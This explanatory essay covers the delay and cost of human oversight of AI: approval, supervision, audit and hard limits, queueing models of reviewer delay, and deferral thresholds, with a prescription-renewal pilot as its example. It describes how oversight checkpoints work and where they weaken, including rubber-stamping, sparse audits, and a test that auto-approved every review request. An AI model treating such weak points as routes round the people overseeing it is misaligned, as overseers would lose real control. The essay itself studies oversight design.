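# The delay and cost of human oversight in high-stakes AI, from healthcare to real-time trading

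## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor, check, correct or stop what the system does. Its best-known name is "human in the loop", a phrase people use loosely. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the phrase combines three older usages. In aviation, the human in the loop was the user who had to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it was the person who authorised a consequential action, and in machine learning, it was the person whose feedback helped train the model. None of these usages specifies when the person acts, but the length of the wait and the errors the person can still prevent both depend on that timing.

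A woman who has taken the same blood-pressure tablets for years asks an AI system to renew her prescription. The system matches her name to the label on the bottle, looks up her latest prescription, asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests, and proposes another 90 days' supply. These steps follow the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) with Doctronic, which is piloting such a system in the state. The proposal is probably right, but it could be wrong if she mentioned a headache and the system treated it as unimportant. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal, a clinician works out whether the drug is the cause. The Utah Medical Board (2026), in a letter objecting to the pilot, also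 cited doses that need adjusting, interactions with new drugs, and medicines that no longer work. At what point could a doctor catch such a mistake?

### Three positions for the person, and limits set in advance

With *approval before action*, which is "human in the loop" in the strict sense, the proposed renewal goes into a doctor's queue and nothing reaches the pharmacy until the doctor signs. The doctor spends time on every case, and every patient waits. In return, the doctor can prevent any error that shows in the record, including the headache. But a doctor who reads the system's summary has little chance of catching an error outside the record, such as a new medicine the system never asked about. Requiring approval for renewals also does nothing about wrongful refusals unless those go to a doctor too.

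With *supervision during action* ("human on the loop"), the system sends the renewal to the pharmacy by itself, while a clinician watches renewals on a screen and can cancel any of them. The patient doesn't wait, but the clinician now spends as much time watching on quiet days as on bad ones. The clinician can still stop the renewal in the headache case, but only by noticing it before the patient collects her tablets. After that, a phone call may help, though she may already have taken some.

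Approving a system's decisions and supervising them can look alike to the person at the screen. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate the two by what happens when the person does nothing. Under approval, there is no output without the person's contribution. Under supervision, the process runs to its end unless the person intervenes. They apply this distinction to an older scale of automation on which, at level 5, the computer acts if the human approves and, at level 6, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. If a doctor who handles prescription renewals falls ill, a level 5 system holds up every renewal, while a level 6 system lets them all through. When the doctor is available, level 5 may cause no more delay than level 6, or even less, since a quick signature may take ten minutes and a two-hour veto window adds two hours every time.

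With *audit after action*, the renewal goes out without making the patient wait, and a doctor reviews all renewals or a sample of them a week or a month later. By the time the doctor sees the headache, the patient may have been taking the tablets for weeks, so the audit comes too late to prevent that error. Someone can still ring her to cut the harm short, and the audit can prevent the next error if the doctor finds that the system dismisses headaches in general and the company corrects it. Baum and Laux class this as a delayed form of on-the-loop control, aimed at the system's future behaviour rather than the decision in hand.

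A check is an audit if it comes after the action, however long the delay. If a doctor reads the day's renewals every evening and the system releases none of them until then, the check still comes before the action. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people who review a system periodically, predicts that after-the-fact review will become more common because it scales better as systems do more by themselves. Some writers add the term "over the loop" for people who set a system's objectives and review its aggregate performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) fairly describes that position as scalable but late to detect individual harm.

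The remaining form of control is the *hard limit*, a rule that people set beforehand and that software enforces by blocking an action without asking anyone. Under the Utah agreement, for instance, the system may renew only the drugs on a fixed list, and it may not handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment. People spend time on these rules before the system starts and whenever they revise them, but the software allows or blocks each action at machine speed. A hard limit can prevent only errors that somebody foresaw and that a machine can test for, so it can block a request for an opioid but can't catch a mistake about the significance of a headache.

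Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, built a prototype that governs AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Software outside the agents intercepts each proposed action and allows it, blocks it, alters it (for example, by removing sensitive text) or pauses it for a person to review. In one sample configuration, the coordinating agent may make at most 25 tool calls, the whole task may cost at most one dollar and run for at most 180 seconds, and an agent must get a person's permission before writing a note. Luo and Leon-Garcia use fixed rules for permissions and budgets, but they describe checks that rely on learned classifiers or another language model as probabilistic, with no absolute assurance.

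In their test, they ran three configurations 50 times each, and a script approved every request for human review so that the runs could finish unattended. That is reasonable for testing the mechanism, but it also shows that a checkpoint can intercept, pause, record and resume as designed without any human judgment.

For some actions, people can exercise control only by setting limits in advance. Baum and Laux mention emergency braking in an automated car, which is over before anyone could correct it, although a person can set the trigger distance beforehand. The same car might need the driver's confirmation to change lanes and let the driver override its choice of route. One driver then holds three positions at once, so whether a human is in the loop depends on the action.

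### What happens while the system waits

Suppose the patient's latest prescription on file has a different dose from the label on her bottle. The system makes a *deferral*, meaning it hands the case to a person, here a doctor, instead of deciding it. The *consultation path* is everything that happens from the system's request for human judgment until it receives an answer it can act on. In this example, the system assembles the case, an alert reaches a doctor, and the doctor opens and reads the case, perhaps asks the patient a question, and replies. Medicine had such paths long before AI. Doctronic's proposal describes one in which a patient discovers at the pharmacy that her prescription has expired, and the pharmacist has to contact the doctor's office for a new one.

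*Latency* is the time between when a person or system could take an action and when the action happens. If a prescription renewal is ready for the doctor at nine on Monday morning and goes out at three on Wednesday afternoon, the latency is 54 hours, even if the doctor spent two minutes on it. *Delay loss* is the harm or lost value from acting later, excluding the doctor's pay. A patient with a week of tablets left loses almost nothing from the delay, but if she took her last tablet on Monday morning, she misses two doses. The renewal follows the same path with the same latency in both cases, so you can't tell much from latency alone about whether a delay matters.

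The *stakes* of an action are the size of the harm if the action is wrong, including how far anyone can undo it. This *reversibility* tends to shrink as time passes. The clinic can cancel a prescription before the patient collects it and can call her afterwards, but nobody can recall a tablet she has swallowed. Stakes can also be high when no single action looks like an accident. The Utah Medical Board warned that patients who keep refilling a medicine without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

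Finally, a system needs a *safe fallback*, meaning something to do while it waits for an answer or when no answer comes in time. Doing nothing is probably the right fallback for a bank transfer to an unknown account, but for a daily medicine it amounts to stopping the treatment. Under the Utah agreement, a system that can't identify the patient or read the prescription tells her that it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support. This keeps tablets away from the wrong person, but a patient with a valid prescription still doesn't get hers. A bridging supply of a few days would be a different fallback, with its own risk if the drug is causing the headache.

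### Three reasons to have a person check

So far the doctor's job has been to catch errors, but that is only one reason to keep a human in the loop. *Humans in the Loop*, a law-review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists several roles. Three matter most for delay and cost: correcting the system, providing accountability, and protecting the dignity of the person the decision affects.

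We can measure how well the doctor catches errors by counting how many of the wrong renewals the doctor stopped and how many sound ones the doctor delayed. If the results are bad enough, catching errors is no longer a reason to keep the check.

One reason to keep a human in the loop is accountability. Rahwan argued in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) that people can then trust that somebody would bear the consequences of a mistake and therefore has a motive to keep mistakes few. To judge whether that holds, one has to ask whether the responsible person understood what the system was doing and could influence it, which an error rate doesn't show. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a case at an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national identity system, in which no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for a refusal of food.

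The opposite failure, in which a person is responsible on paper but has no real power over the outcome, is also common. Crootof and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, in which staff mistakenly uncovered the reactor core. An instrument had shown a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. Boeing at first blamed the pilots for two crashes of its 737 Max that killed 346 people. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system, and the pilots' training material on that system was inadequate. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses a more technical argument to reach a similar conclusion, that human-in-the-loop set-ups often fail for reasons outside the human's control and that a law that ignores this risks making the human a scapegoat.

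Respect for the person affected is the hardest of the three to define. When a judge uses a computer-generated risk score in a parole decision, many people would say that the prisoner is owed a hearing by another human being, even if the score were more accurate than the judge. European data-protection law points in this direction by restricting decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux note that this wording is weak, because a person who signs everything could satisfy it, and contrast it with the EU AI Act's demand that people oversee high-risk systems effectively. It is doubtful how much respect should count in a repeat prescription, since many patients would presumably rather have their tablets today than wait days for a stranger to sign.

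Where the person should be placed also depends on which of these purposes they serve. An audit can serve accountability well, since someone examines the record and answers for it, but it can't prevent errors in the cases examined. A study that counts errors with and without a doctor could show a good deal about error-catching but almost nothing about accountability or respect.

### Too late, or not at all

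A human check can do harm when it arrives too late or takes too much staff time. The missed doses are an example of the first, and the doctor's hours are an example of the second, because a doctor who is reading routine renewals is not seeing patients. Crootof and colleagues warn that a combined system can end up with the worst of both worlds, in which human slowness blocks the machine's speed and the machine's speed prevents people from making an informed decision. Approval before action, the strongest and slowest form of control, is the most exposed to this. Under a heavy load, reviewers tend to start rubber-stamping, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The patient then still waits 54 hours for a review that provides very little benefit.

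Better design can remove some of the conflict, but *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), an analysis of policing, argues that part of it is built in. In its account, a narrow tool does a limited technical job while a human adds context and judgment. A general-purpose system takes over the analysis itself, so it can deliver the promised degree of automation only to the extent that people relax their oversight. This may be too strong as a general rule, since checking an answer is sometimes much quicker than producing it, but it fits the renewal case fairly well. The Utah system works through an eight-part assessment modelled on what a physician would do. A doctor saves no time by repeating all eight parts, but has to rely on the system to have asked the right questions if they read only the result.

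Removing the check also carries a risk that is easy to overlook, because rare, severe errors barely change an average. Suppose one renewal in a thousand is dangerous. A doctor who had to approve every renewal would at least have a chance to catch it before the patient took anything. If a doctor instead audits a random tenth of the thousand at the end of the month, there is a 90% chance that the sample won't include the dangerous one.

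## How does a human check add delay and expense?

In the renewal example, the doctor spent two minutes on a prescription that took 54 hours to go out. Following one case along the consultation path shows where the rest of that time goes and what it costs.

### From the request to the answer

When the patient's bottle shows a different dose from the prescription on file, the system first has to detect that it needs a person's help. A simple rule, such as "the two doses must match", does this almost instantly. *SARC*, a working paper on controls for AI agents (Besanson, 2026), gives times of microseconds to a few milliseconds for simple checks and tens of seconds for a call to a strong language model. Detection can also fail, in which case no one is alerted. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which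 outpatients talked to an audio chatbot and a nurse stepped in when the software detected uncertainty. The software missed six of the 40 answers that researchers later identified as uncertain or potentially harmful.

Next, an alert has to reach someone who is on duty and has the authority to decide. The case waits until that person is free. The doctor then interrupts other work and will need time afterwards to resume it. Before deciding, the doctor has to find out what the patient takes, who last changed the dose, and why. The decision itself may take seconds. Finally, the answer has to return in a form the system can act on. In Besanson's design, if the reviewer changes the proposed action instead of approving it, the software runs its checks again on the new version.

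Better tools can speed up detection, alerting and the return of the answer, and they can save a lot of time on context. For example, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a review screen that puts the AI's note beside the full transcript, so a physician can check a statement at its source. Tools help less with the interruption, because how disruptive it is depends on what the doctor was doing at the time. Waiting time depends on how many other cases there are, and a queue can form at any step that needs a person. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors have very serious consequences, includes an identity check for some submissions and warns that a second queue forms if submissions outpace the checks.

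### One reviewer and a queue

Suppose cases reach one reviewer at random, at an average of λ an hour, and the reviewer completes μ an hour when busy. W is the average time from a case's arrival to its answer, and L is the average number of cases waiting or under review. By Little's law, a general rule about queues, L = λW. If 10 cases arrive an hour and each is answered six minutes after it arrives, an average of one case is waiting or under review.

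A new case finds L cases ahead of it on average. Each of those takes 1/μ hours, and so does the new case, which gives W = (L + 1)/μ. Putting λW in place of L gives W = (λW + 1)/μ, and solving for W gives

W = 1/(μ − λ)

The delay therefore depends on the gap between how many cases the reviewer can complete in an hour and how many arrive. Suppose the reviewer can complete 20 cases an hour, or one every three minutes, and earns $90 an hour whether or not there is a case to read. *Utilisation*, written ρ, is the share of the reviewer's working time spent on cases, which here is the arrival rate divided by the completion rate, λ/μ.

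| Cases an hour | Utilisation | Average time to an answer | Share taking over 10 minutes | Reviewer's pay per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 19% | $9.00 |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes | 51% | $5.63 |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 85% | $4.74 |

Keeping a reviewer busier lowers the cost per case but lengthens the wait for an answer. If each review takes three minutes, going from 10 to 19 cases an hour nearly halves the pay per case, but answers take ten times as long because cases wait in a queue. At 20 cases an hour, the formula gives no finite wait because the backlog keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes capping total review time, for instance at 100 hours a week, but its design also has to limit how many cases enter, since the excess would otherwise pile up.

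The column on answers that take over 10 minutes matters when an answer has a deadline. In one of Besanson's examples, software holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more until a manager approves or rejects it, and refuses the order if no answer comes within 10 minutes. With the reviewer above, answers would take six minutes on average, but about a fifth of the orders would miss the deadline (in practice slightly fewer, because refused orders leave the queue). Besanson treats refusal as the safe fallback and argues that allowing unanswered orders instead would make the check worthless under load.

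In a busy queue, each additional case also delays the others. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, separate the labour cost of a review from its congestion cost, which is the delay it imposes on later cases. This delay can be estimated from the average number of cases in the system, L = λ/(μ − λ). The derivative with respect to λ, μ/(μ − λ)², is the total time that one extra case adds. At 10 cases an hour, an extra case spends six minutes in the system and delays the others by a total of six minutes. At 19 an hour, it spends an hour there and delays the others by a total of 19 hours. At either rate, reviewing the extra case takes three minutes of labour, or $4.50.

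Reviewers can reduce delay by sharing a queue. If two reviewers have separate queues that each receive 19 cases an hour, a case takes an hour on average, including the review. If they share one queue that receives 38, the average falls to about 31 minutes for the same pay, because neither reviewer sits idle while cases wait for the other. Besanson gives the standard formula for several reviewers, in which the average wait before review is the probability of having to wait divided by the spare capacity. Here the probability is about 93% and the spare capacity is two cases an hour, so the wait is 28 minutes, and the review adds three.

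This gain requires that either reviewer can take any case, which is often untrue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, point out that the bottleneck is usually a small group, such as senior reviewers or the specialists who handle escalations. In a clinic with ten doctors and one cardiologist, questions about heart drugs all wait for the cardiologist.

### When requests surge together

The one-reviewer formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the reviewer takes them in order and does nothing else, and that nobody gives up waiting. It also assumes that the reviewer reads as carefully with twenty cases waiting as with two, which is doubtful. Review times must also follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short, a few are long, and the time already spent on a case does not help predict the time left.

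Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general formula that relaxes the last assumption. It multiplies the wait before review by (1 + c²)/2, where c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. More variable review times therefore lengthen the wait even if the average stays the same. For exponential times, c² is 1 and the wait is unchanged. If every review took exactly three minutes, c² would be 0 and the wait at 19 cases an hour would fall from 57 minutes to about 28.

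Requests for human review cause more trouble when they arrive in bunches. If a pharmacy chain changes its labels and the renewal system can no longer read the doses, every affected patient needs a person's help at the same time. Wang and Rachev build their model around periods like this, when a system's reliability drops and its need for human help rises. They note that a team of experts can't expand in seconds the way rented computing power can, and that retraining the model may take hours or weeks.

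Suppose 10 cases an hour reach our reviewer over an eight-hour day, except in one early hour when 50 arrive. The day's average is 15 an hour, and the formula gives 12 minutes for that rate. But the reviewer completes only 20 cases in the busy hour, leaving a backlog of 30. A case that arrives at the end of that hour waits about an hour and a half. The backlog then shrinks by only 10 cases an hour, so clearing it takes three more hours. In all, 80 of the day's 120 cases wait about 45 minutes on average, and 50 of those 80 arrived in the busy hour.

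Bartolucci and Vivo adjust their formula for irregular arrivals by using a larger variability factor. This is reasonable when arrivals bunch around a stable average, but a long-run average can't describe an hour when arrivals exceed capacity and a backlog builds. Driverless cars in San Francisco produced such a backlog of requests, which a later section describes. One remedy is for the system to defer fewer cases as the backlog grows, but this means accepting more unchecked errors.

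### What the money pays for

The reviewer's pay covers review time and standby cover. Three minutes of reading costs $4.50. At 10 cases an hour, each case costs $9.00, and the other $4.50 pays for somebody to be available when no case is waiting. At 19 cases an hour, standby costs only 24 cents a case. Standby keeps the answer time at six minutes, so it isn't waste.

The calculation should include losses from delay as well as pay. Raising the reviewer's load from 16 cases an hour to 19 saves 89 cents of pay per case but adds 45 minutes of delay. If an hour's delay costs more than about $1.20 per case, the change loses money overall. A patient with a week of tablets left loses little by waiting, so the busier reviewer is the better choice for that case.

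Training is mostly a fixed cost, so it adds more to the cost of each case when a reviewer handles fewer cases. A ten-hour course at $90 an hour adds $9 per case if the reviewer then handles 100 cases, and 9 cents if they handle 10,000. Setting up the system also takes staff time. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports that before one Dutch hospital let clinicians use such drafts, a team revised the instructions to the model over three to six rounds and six physicians tested the results for three months.

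False alarms, which are requests for help in cases the system would have got right, take up as much of the queue as real errors. If one request in 20 involves an error and the reviewer catches all of them, each error caught costs about $113 at $5.63 a case. Besanson argues that an agent that anticipates the rules, and so sends half as many requests, helps an overloaded queue more than extra staff would. In the example with 19 cases an hour, this is true of cost but not of speed. Halving the requests brings the average time to just under six minutes, while a second reviewer would bring it to about four but double the pay.

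Reviewers have to correct the errors they find, and someone later has to correct any they missed. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), researcher Preum warns that AI drafts could shift the bottleneck and leave doctors "playing AI janitor".

Missed errors can lengthen the wait in a queue even when AI shortens the average task. Bartolucci and Vivo illustrate this with invented numbers. A task takes an hour on average by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking the draft, and 15% of drafts contain a missed error that later takes well over two hours to fix, so the average falls to 51 minutes. But if a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a wait of 42 minutes before anyone starts on it, against 33 minutes by hand, because a few very long repairs delay everything behind them. The wait is shorter with AI only when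 tasks arrive faster than about 0.76 an hour, when the manual team is already under pressure. AI can relieve an overloaded team only if checking time plus expected repair time is less than the time the work takes by hand, however fast the AI produces its draft.

### How long people take to check AI output

In the measured cases, the time saved seems to depend on what the AI's output lets the reviewer skip. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), four participants extracted facts from patients' records for a research database. Each did 10 patients by hand and 10 by checking and correcting values that a language model had extracted, with links to the passages it had used. With the AI, the median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6, and accuracy rose from 68% to 89%.

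The patients in this test had a median of 279 notes each, so most of the manual work was presumably searching. The median time for the date of diagnosis fell from 1.08 minutes to 0.22, but the time for smoking history did not differ significantly. The links shortened the context step of the consultation path, but they also narrowed what the reviewer saw, so the reviewer couldn't tell when the model had missed a value. The test was small, a single clinician prepared the reference answers, and Neuse and colleagues did not evaluate the cost of computing and maintenance.

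Physicians can also save time by reviewing an AI system's interview with a patient instead of conducting it themselves. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, actors played patients, an AI system took their histories and drafted notes, and experienced physicians edited and approved the results. This took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text, though the comparison is approximate because the consultation times came from an earlier study. The physicians judged that 40% of the notes' sections needed edits likely to matter clinically. They also spent slightly longer on the AI's notes than on notes by human clinicians, probably because the AI's were wordier.

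Using AI to draft replies to patients' messages has produced much smaller savings, if any. A doctor has to read the patient's message anyway, so the draft adds reading. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) followed 122 physicians and 10,679 replies in San Diego. With drafts, reading time rose by 21.8%, replies became 17.9% longer, and the time spent writing them did not change significantly. Drafts took an average of 55 seconds to appear on a day when the vendor measured them. If none was ready within four minutes, the doctor saw the message without one, which is a sensible and safe fallback because a missing draft doesn't hold up the message.

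At the Dutch hospital, clinicians who used a substantial part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds to read before acting and 74 seconds to write. Those who started from a blank page took 34 and 88 seconds. Total time did not differ significantly, with medians of 153 and 157 seconds. Clinicians who opened a draft and then discarded most of it took a median of 171 seconds. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so one group may have had easier messages. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues also excluded messages with more than ten minutes of reading or six of writing, because those probably included interruptions. This makes sense for timing the task, but a hospital measuring how long patients wait needs to include the interruptions.

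NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median response time of 331 seconds with an AI draft and 355 without, but the time spent reviewing drafts often cancelled out this saving. Clinicians started from the draft in only 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, and clinicians in real-world pilots edited nearly every draft. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites an average of 4.5 minutes of editing per AI-written consultation note in simulations and notes that few studies measure the editing burden.

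Adapting drafts to each doctor's writing style may help. The Dartmouth researchers reported that it reduced editing by 26%, but this figure describes how closely the drafts matched doctors' replies. They have left measuring actual editing time to future work (Patient Care Online, 2026), so the figure can't yet be used to plan staffing.

El Arab and colleagues found this gap throughout their review of 28 reports on AI in nursing and related work. Researchers commonly presented human review as a safeguard, but it was "rarely measured as work". The uncounted tasks included verification, correction, repeating questions to patients, handling exceptions, escalation, reconciling records and monitoring. In one trial, an AI system interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, and the consultation time fell from 4.41 minutes to 3.14. But patients first spent 3.51 minutes with the system, specialists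 also had to read its reports, and nobody reported the total time.

Another project used an AI system to telephone patients before procedures, with a nurse reviewing every call. Its researchers estimated 8.9 minutes of nursing time per patient, against 20 minutes for the usual preparation. They calculated the 8.9 minutes from the times at which nurses signed reports, excluding gaps of 40 minutes or more, while the 20 minutes was the nurses' own estimate. The project had no concurrent comparison group. The saving may well be real, but its size is uncertain. El Arab and colleagues recommend measuring the whole episode, from the start of the task until someone has verified that it is complete. Without such figures, a hospital can't estimate μ or tell whether its reviewers are at 50% or 95% utilisation.

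## When is a human check worth its delay and cost?

A human check is worth having when the losses it prevents exceed the reviewer's pay plus the losses from delay and mistaken interventions. This is a short calculation for a single case.

### The break-even point for one case

In the prescription renewal example, let p be the probability that the AI system's proposed renewal is wrong. A doctor who reviews a wrong renewal catches the error with probability d, which avoids a loss of L. On average, each review prevents a loss of p·d·L.

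The review can also do damage. With probability 1 − p the renewal is right, and the doctor then overturns it anyway with probability f, at a loss of M. Every review also costs c in staff time and D in delay loss, even if it changes nothing. The system should therefore ask the doctor if

p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·M + c + D

Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the break-even point:

p* = (fM + c + D)/(dL + fM)

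This is the natural choice for the *deferral threshold*, the estimated probability of error above which a case goes to a person.

As an invented example, suppose the doctor catches 70% of wrong renewals (d = 0.7) and overturns 1% of sound ones (f = 0.01). Refusing a sound renewal costs $200 because the patient has to come in for an appointment. The review costs $5, and the delay costs only $1 because the patient has a week of tablets left. If a wrong renewal leads to a $10,000 hospital stay, p* is 8/7,002, or about 0.11%, so review saves money if more than about one renewal in 875 is wrong. If a wrong renewal leads only to $500 of extra clinic visits, p* is 2.3%, or about one in 44.

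If the patient took her last tablet this morning and the delay loss is $100, the break-even point for the $10,000 error rises to about 1.5%.

| Loss avoided (L) | Delay loss (D) | Catch rate (d) | Break-even point (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1 | 70% | 0.11% |
| $10,000 | $100 | 70% | 1.5% |
| $10,000 | $1 | 20% | 0.40% |
| $500 | $1 | 70% | 2.3% |
| $500 | $100 | 70% | 30% |
| $500 | $1 | 20% | 7.8% |

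A doctor who catches only 20% of errors is worth consulting about the $10,000 error even when errors are quite rare, but much less often about the $500 one. The catch rate, d, tends to fall as the doctor's workload rises, so treating it as fixed is risky. For simplicity, the formula includes the delay loss even when the renewal is wrong and the patient is better off waiting, but this barely matters when p is a few per cent or less.

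A more important limitation is that the formula compares only acting unchecked and asking a person, although the system could also refuse by itself. Suppose an immediate refusal avoids the whole $500 if the renewal is wrong and costs $200 if it is right. With a delay loss of $1, acting is cheapest when p is below 2.3%, refusing is cheapest when p is above about 55%, and review is cheapest in between. With a delay loss of $100, review is never cheapest, because the delay costs more than the doctor's judgment is worth. Acting is then cheapest when p is below about 29%, and refusing is cheapest when p is above that.

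### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of letting a classifier reject hard cases is almost as old as machine classification. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) considered a machine that could either identify a printed character or reject it. Some characters were spoiled by worn type or electrical noise. Chow assigned a weight to each possible consequence and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss.

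The simplest version has three costs, for a correct reading, an error and a rejection. Highleyman (1962), who credited Chow with the general solution, set the first at zero and made an error more expensive than a rejection. It is then best to reject a character when the probability of error exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs 20 times as much as a rejection, the machine should reject any character it is more than 5% likely to misread. This is the break-even formula with a perfect reviewer (d = 1, f = 0), where p* reduces to (c + D)/L.

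Chow's rule doesn't consider what happens after the machine rejects a case. Somebody still has to decide, and that person also makes mistakes. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed *learning to defer*, in which the system takes that person's skill into account. They proved that the older approach is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every example. They give the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on melanomas without pigment. Under a fixed rejection cost, the model passes those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

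Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all mistakes are equally bad and asking the expert is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. The break-even formula gives the same result. After a review, the chance of a wrong outcome is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f, which is smaller than p exactly when p·d exceeds (1 − p)·f. For the doctor above, the two sides are equal at p = 1.4%. If the system is wrong less often than that, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, even a free and instant review makes the outcome worse on average.

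They also showed why it can be wasteful to train the AI first and decide about deferral later. Suppose a simple classifier can fit only one of two groups of patients, and the doctor is already perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained by itself compromises between the groups and fits neither, but one trained together with the deferral rule can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the doctor.

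Later work often adds a charge for consulting the expert. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferral as a weight times the expert's error, plus a fixed charge for the consultation. This is close to the break-even formula, which separates missed errors from false alarms and pay from delay. A fixed charge is reasonable if an expert is always free, but it can't be right if cases wait in a queue.

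### Deferring to a busy expert

In a queue, D should include both a case's own wait and the delay it adds for other cases. For the single reviewer in the earlier example, these total 12 minutes at 10 cases an hour and 20 hours at 19. If an hour of waiting costs $1 per case, D is 20 cents in the quiet queue and $20 in the busy one. With the same AI and reviewer, the break-even point for the $500 error rises from 2.0% to 7.7%.

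*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) develops a rule for deciding when to send social media posts to human reviewers. It cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, which is four million posts a month per reviewer. Platforms commonly estimate how harmful a post is, leave it up if the estimate is below a fixed threshold, remove it if the estimate is above a second, higher threshold, and send it to a reviewer if it falls in between. Lykouris and Weng object that fixed thresholds ignore changes in the number of posts and reviewers, and that average harm is a poor guide to what a reviewer can add.

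An invented example shows how average harm can be a poor guide to which posts need human review. Half the posts of type A do one unit of harm an hour and half do one unit of good, so the average is zero and the type looks borderline. A fifth of the posts of type B do ten units of harm an hour and the rest do five units of good, so the average is two units of good and a threshold rule might well leave them all up. Leaving up every type B post loses an average of two units per post each hour, while leaving up or removing every type A post loses only half a unit. A reviewer who can tell the posts apart therefore prevents four times as much loss on type B.

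Under Lykouris and Weng's rule, the system computes the loss that a review could avoid over the time the post would stay visible. It multiplies this loss by a weight and admits the post to the queue if the result exceeds the estimated delay loss, which is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. With a weight of 1 and posts that stay visible for ten hours, the system would admit type B posts while fewer than 20 are waiting, and type A posts only while fewer than five are. Nobody has to forecast the day's traffic, because the queue length indicates how scarce reviewers are.

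Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, published in October, put the expert's queue into the calculation explicitly. In each round, a language model answers a query, and the system either returns the answer or defers the query to an expert. The cost of the round is

c_hold·B + c_exp·A + c_e·(1 − A)·(1 − Y)

Here B is the number of queries waiting, and A is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. Y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The system incurs a holding cost for every waiting query, a fee for each deferral and a penalty for each wrong answer it returns. Saketos and colleagues proved that the best policy defers a query only if the expected cost of an error exceeds the marginal cost of deferral. That marginal cost is the fee plus the expected increase in future costs from adding one query to the queue.

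The paper's main tests assigned a penalty of 1 to an error, 0.25 to a deferral and 0.03 per round to each waiting query. A query arrived every round, but the expert finished one in only 35% of rounds. Without a queue, the system should defer any answer that is more than 25% likely to be wrong. With the queue, the paper's formula gives a minimum threshold of about 31%, which applies in the last round if no queries are waiting. If seven are waiting, the threshold rises to about 91%, so the system should return even an answer that is very probably wrong.

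The system also has to learn how far to trust the model. Saketos and colleagues had each of two small Qwen language models answer every question 20 times, and used the share of answers that agreed as the confidence score. The score was informative on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and NuminaMath, but nearly useless on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time.

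The system learns how accurate its answers are at a given confidence level only from the cases it defers, because nobody checks the answers it accepts. If its answers happen to be right in a few early reviews, it may overestimate its accuracy, stop deferring cases at that level, and never discover the mistake. The algorithm therefore assumes the lowest accuracy that the reviews so far make plausible. On MedMCQA, a policy that took the agreement score at face value lost 20 to 65 times as much as the best version of this algorithm, measured against a policy that knew the true accuracies. In mathematics, the face-value policy was usually competitive.

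In both models, the reviewers are always right. In their tests, Saketos and colleagues used the datasets' answer keys in place of an expert. An expert who caught only 70% of errors would provide 70% of the benefit, which would raise the lowest threshold from 31% to about 44%.

The algorithm might make this correction by itself. If the expert misses 30% of errors, the system records an error rate 30% too low, and the expected benefit of asking that expert falls by the same 30%. But the system's estimate of its own accuracy is then too high. False alarms are worse, because an expert who overturns correct answers makes the model look unreliable, so the system sends that expert even more cases.

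### Equal accuracy, unequal need for review

Two equally accurate AI systems can need very different amounts of human work, depending on whether the answers they flag include the wrong ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, measured this with 16 AI agents and 750 clinical audit questions. One question was whether a patient in intensive care developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searched the patient's record, applied the clinical standard, and gave a verdict with a confidence percentage. Verdicts below a confidence threshold went to review.

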